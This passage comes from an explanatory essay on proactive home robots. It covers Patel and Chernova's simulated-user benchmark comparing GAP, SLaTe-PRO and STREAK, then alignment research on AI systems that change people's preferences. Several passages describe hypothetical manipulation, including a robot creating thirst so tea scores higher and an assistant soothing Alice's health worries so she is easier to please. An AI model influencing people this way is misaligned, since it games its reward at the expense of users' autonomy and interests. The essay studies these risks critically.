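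The language model gpt-4o-mini played the other user. When the robot did something unexpected, the model received the day's history and the user's planned moves for the next two hours. It chose whether she would accept the change, undo it or take the object straight to where she needed it. For example, if the robot left her cereal bowl on the counter instead of the table, she might make her cereal on the counter.

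Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would make 100 moves without the robot. The robot saves her 30 of them, she has to correct 10 because an object is in the wrong place, and she makes 5 extra moves to undo things. The net saving is 25% and the share of perturbed moves is 10%. The F1 score combines correct, wrong and missed actions in a number between 0 and 1. With 60 moves that the robot did nothing about, it is

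2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 10 + 5 + 60) = 0.44.

SLaTe-PRO, an earlier method from the same group, scored 0.634 offline, but 0.264 with the scripted user and 0.216 with the language-model user. STREAK, a method from another group, scored higher offline, at 0.677, but 0.296 with the scripted user and 0.002 with the language-model user. A designer who relied on the offline scores would have picked STREAK, which did worse with the language-model user, the more responsive of the two.

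The work saved shows more clearly what went wrong. The plain language model in this table is gpt-4o-mini again, predicting the user's next moves from up to 14 days of activity. GAP is Patel and Chernova's own method, and the oracle knows what the user will do next:

| Method | Net moves saved, language-model user | Moves perturbed | Net moves saved, scripted user | Moves perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
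| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With STREAK, somebody who would have made 100 moves alone had to make about 260, even after Patel and Chernova limited STREAK to two actions per time step to stop its behaviour from running out of control. The scripted user never puts anything back for its own sake, so even a badly behaved robot can't get a negative score with her.

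The size of the negative scores depends on how readily the simulated person undoes things. The sample prompt lets her undo a move if she has no foreseeable use for the object, although in one of its examples she leaves a mug alone in that situation. STREAK's score would probably have been less negative with a more easy-going person. The plain language model was gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

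### How GAP predicts and plans

GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning) tries to work out what a person's moves are for, while SLaTe-PRO and STREAK predict the moves directly. It works in five steps:

1. A language model divides each day's log into goals and names them, for example "cereal_or_oatmeal_breakfast". It can merge or rename goals as it sees more days.
2. For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the moves involved, with the probability that each move follows another and their usual timing.
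3. As the person acts, GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about which goals she is pursuing and how far she has got. Each move makes some guesses more likely and others less. This technique is called a particle filter.
4. A neural network predicts which goal she will take up next, and when.
5. A planner considers any move with a confidence above 10%. It gives less weight to moves that depend on an earlier step, come too early, or resemble ones she has reversed before.

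The planner also learns how far ahead to act. It starts with a limit of 30 minutes for each kind of move, adds 1.7 minutes after a success and subtracts 3.3 after a reversal. The limit therefore settles where she reverses about one move in three.

If GAP learned that the woman's afternoon tea involves a cup, a tin and the kettle, it could still recognise the goal when the cup was already on her desk. A program that predicts only single moves might wait for her to fetch the cup. This probably explains much of GAP's advantage, because people usually keep the same goal when they change the order of their moves. GAP was also more accurate when it helped with a goal the user had already begun than when it prepared for a later one. With the language-model user, 62% of its actions were correct in the first case and 53% in the second.

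GAP saved about two fifths as many moves as the oracle. Even the oracle couldn't save them all, because it acted one time step ahead and people often make several moves in quick succession.

### Learning from days the robot has altered

Patel and Chernova also show mathematically how mistakes can build up. They assume that each mistake leaves the room a little less like the robot's training data and so makes further mistakes more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts out wrong 10% of the time and that each mistake adds 5 percentage points. After 18 mistakes it is wrong every time. The first mistake takes 10 steps on average, but later ones come faster, so all 18 take about 51 steps. The assumption is pessimistic, since people put things back and a robot can learn from being corrected, but STREAK's results with the language-model user suggest that something like this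 can happen.

The robots retrained every five days on everything that had happened so far, including their own actions. To measure the effect of including those actions, Patel and Chernova had each robot only watch the scripted user until the last five days. After this training, GAP saved 36.1% of moves instead of 30.8%, and SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% instead of 16.6%. But GAP also perturbed more moves, 16.0% instead of 10.1%, presumably because it couldn't learn which of its actions the user reversed. STREAK saved almost nothing after this training, although its designers had built it to cope with changing households.

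Patel and Chernova tried deleting the robot's rejected actions from the training data, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat them. With the scripted user, the net saving fell by 14.3 percentage points and the share of perturbed moves rose by 19.1. They think this is because the cleaned data describe a home where nothing is in the wrong place. The robot still makes mistakes, and then has to act in a room with a cup on the wrong shelf, but its training data no longer include examples of such rooms. It would make more sense to keep the rejected actions and mark them as rejected.

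### What the simulation leaves out

The experiment involved no real people, so it doesn't show how often anyone would accept, undo or resent the robot's help. It also counts every move equally, apart from the unmeasured extra trouble of a perturbed one, so carrying a heavy pot counts the same as carrying a spoon. An interruption doesn't count at all unless the person has to move something. This helps explain why GAP did best with a confidence threshold of only 10%. A robot that breaks someone's concentration with every wrong guess would need a much higher threshold.

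The simulated people's goals hardly change, either. The language-model user can start a planned goal early but can't take up a new one, so Δ*V* stays close to zero. The experiment therefore measures only whether the robot saves work that the person would have done anyway. The woman at the desk wasn't going to make tea, so bringing it to her saves no moves. It still creates value, but this test would have counted it as a mistake.

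*COOPERA* (2025) had already simulated people who had their own traits and habits, had intentions that varied over whole days, and gave the robot feedback. Patel and Chernova's main advance is measuring the work a robot creates as well as the work it saves.

### Drift, adaptation and influence

A robot's model of a person can go out of date for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

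Her preferences may change for reasons unrelated to the robot. For example, she might stop liking green tea after a cold. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a gap, which can appear at any time, between her true preferences at time *t* and the robot's stored estimate of them. The robot should update its records, but first it has to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. In a simulated smart home, *AdaHome* (2026) tested an assistant that retrieves past interactions. The assistant followed lasting changes only 30% of the time.

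The reason a preference changed also matters. In *Moral Change or Noise* (2025), some participants came to base their moral choices on fewer features of each case over several sessions. Their earlier choices are the better guide if they had stopped thinking about all the information, but their later choices are better if they had worked out what mattered to them.

Or she may want different things because the robot's help has changed her circumstances. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she has time to make a vegetable omelette, which she may have preferred all along. A robot that keeps planning for scrambled eggs will be less useful than one that expects the omelette. Patel and Chernova prove that a robot optimized for a person's recorded goals can never do better than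 one optimized for the goals she adopts once she has help, and that the two do equally well if her goals don't change. The robot should therefore treat its early recordings as evidence of what she did without help.

Finally, the robot may influence her preferences themselves. Suppose it brings her salty biscuits at half past two and tea at three. The biscuits make her thirsty, so the tea is worth more to her, and Δ*V* goes up. In Patel and Chernova's formula, the value of tea can depend on her thirst but not on who caused it. A robot that maximised this measure for long enough might learn to create wants that it can easily satisfy.

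### Whose preferences count, earlier or later?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. The choice is harder if the assistant has since been soothing her worries about her health, having learned that this satisfies her more than nagging. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

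In a model of such cases, the reward function can change along with the world. Each action takes the person from one state and reward function, (*s*, θ), to another, (*s*′, θ′). A system influences someone if her reward functions over time differ from what they would have been had the system done nothing. Patel and Chernova's measure makes a similar comparison, but of the person's completed goals instead of her preferences.

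Another example shows how much depends on the choice of reward function. An AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially rates each exposure at −100, but after the first one he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each at +100. Over five exposures, the total is −500 by his original preferences and +500 by his final ones. If each exposure is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300.

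Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what a system should maximise:

| Criterion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock her into old preferences |
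| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided the system doesn't influence her preferences | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly |
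| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Often permits only inaction |

They think recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement come closest to the real-time criterion. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings comes closest to the final one, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They classify Yudkowsky's proposal, which would have given Fred the box with the diamond in it, as a privileged reward.

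Acting on a person's earliest preferences can also go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and draw him back to conspiracy theories if he loses interest. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

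Making the system plan only a short way ahead doesn't reliably help either. This rules out slow kinds of influence, but clickbait is rewarded at once and the loss of trust comes later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. But Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will change a person whenever she would give higher average ratings after being changed.

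Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction:

expected reward under θ of the policy ≥ expected reward under θ of doing nothing, for every θ.

From these policies, it picks one for which any other allowed policy that is better for some versions of the person is worse for others. Under this rule, a robot could bring the woman a glass of water if no version of her would mind. It couldn't bring coffee to someone who is cutting down, even if she would later be glad of it. For Bob, the only allowed policy is to do nothing.

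That answer is right for Bob only because the story is about conspiracy theories. If it were about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same, but most people would judge the case differently. Carroll and colleagues make this point, which resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour. Mathematics can be used to show that two versions of a person disagree, but somebody still has to decide which one to trust. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

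### Replies that allow some influence

One response is to follow what the person would want if she were better informed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for changes that come from learning. If the woman stops buying a tea because she has found out how the farm treats its pickers, the robot has more reason to follow her later preference. But this approach doesn't help when someone's values change without her learning anything, since neither her old values nor her new ones are better informed. The paper concludes that designers need to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes of value.

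Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to limit how a system may change someone while it tries to improve her life. One limit is on conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as a craving and a long-term commitment. If *D* measures the conflict at time *t*, the system must keep

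Σ γ^*t* *D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Another limit is on how much she would regret the whole course of events from the standpoint of her final preferences.

Alice's assistant could satisfy both by soothing her worries about her health. That would remove the conflict between her craving for fast food and her commitment to eating well, and she would have no regrets afterwards. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and in a case like Alice's, most of the protection would have to come from these limits. Someone would again have to specify which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

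### Months with real people

Testing any of this properly would mean leaving a proactive robot with someone for months, but the long studies so far have examined other questions. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) followed nine households for six months to see how they used the robot and whether they kept using it. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (2019) reports on a robot that spent a month in the homes of 17 autistic children. It adapted its teaching to each child, and all of them improved at the skills it taught. In *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), older adults had an assistive robot called Gymmy at home for six weeks, partly so that its novelty would wear off. Recent work described as longitudinal can also be short. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026),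 each participant taught a pair of robot arms over three visits.

The best evidence that an assistant can change what people want comes from chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study done with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people randomly assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones, so general changes in attitudes to AI over the month can't explain the difference.

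These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom the participants turned to afterwards. It is also unclear whether the conversations gave people a new preference or helped them discover one. In Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, people rated an AI's emotional support more highly after five minutes with it than they had expected to, even if they had asked for a human partner. Some may only have corrected a mistaken guess, as the woman might if the robot brought her oolong and she liked it. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the oolong would count as influence, as the conspiracy theories do.
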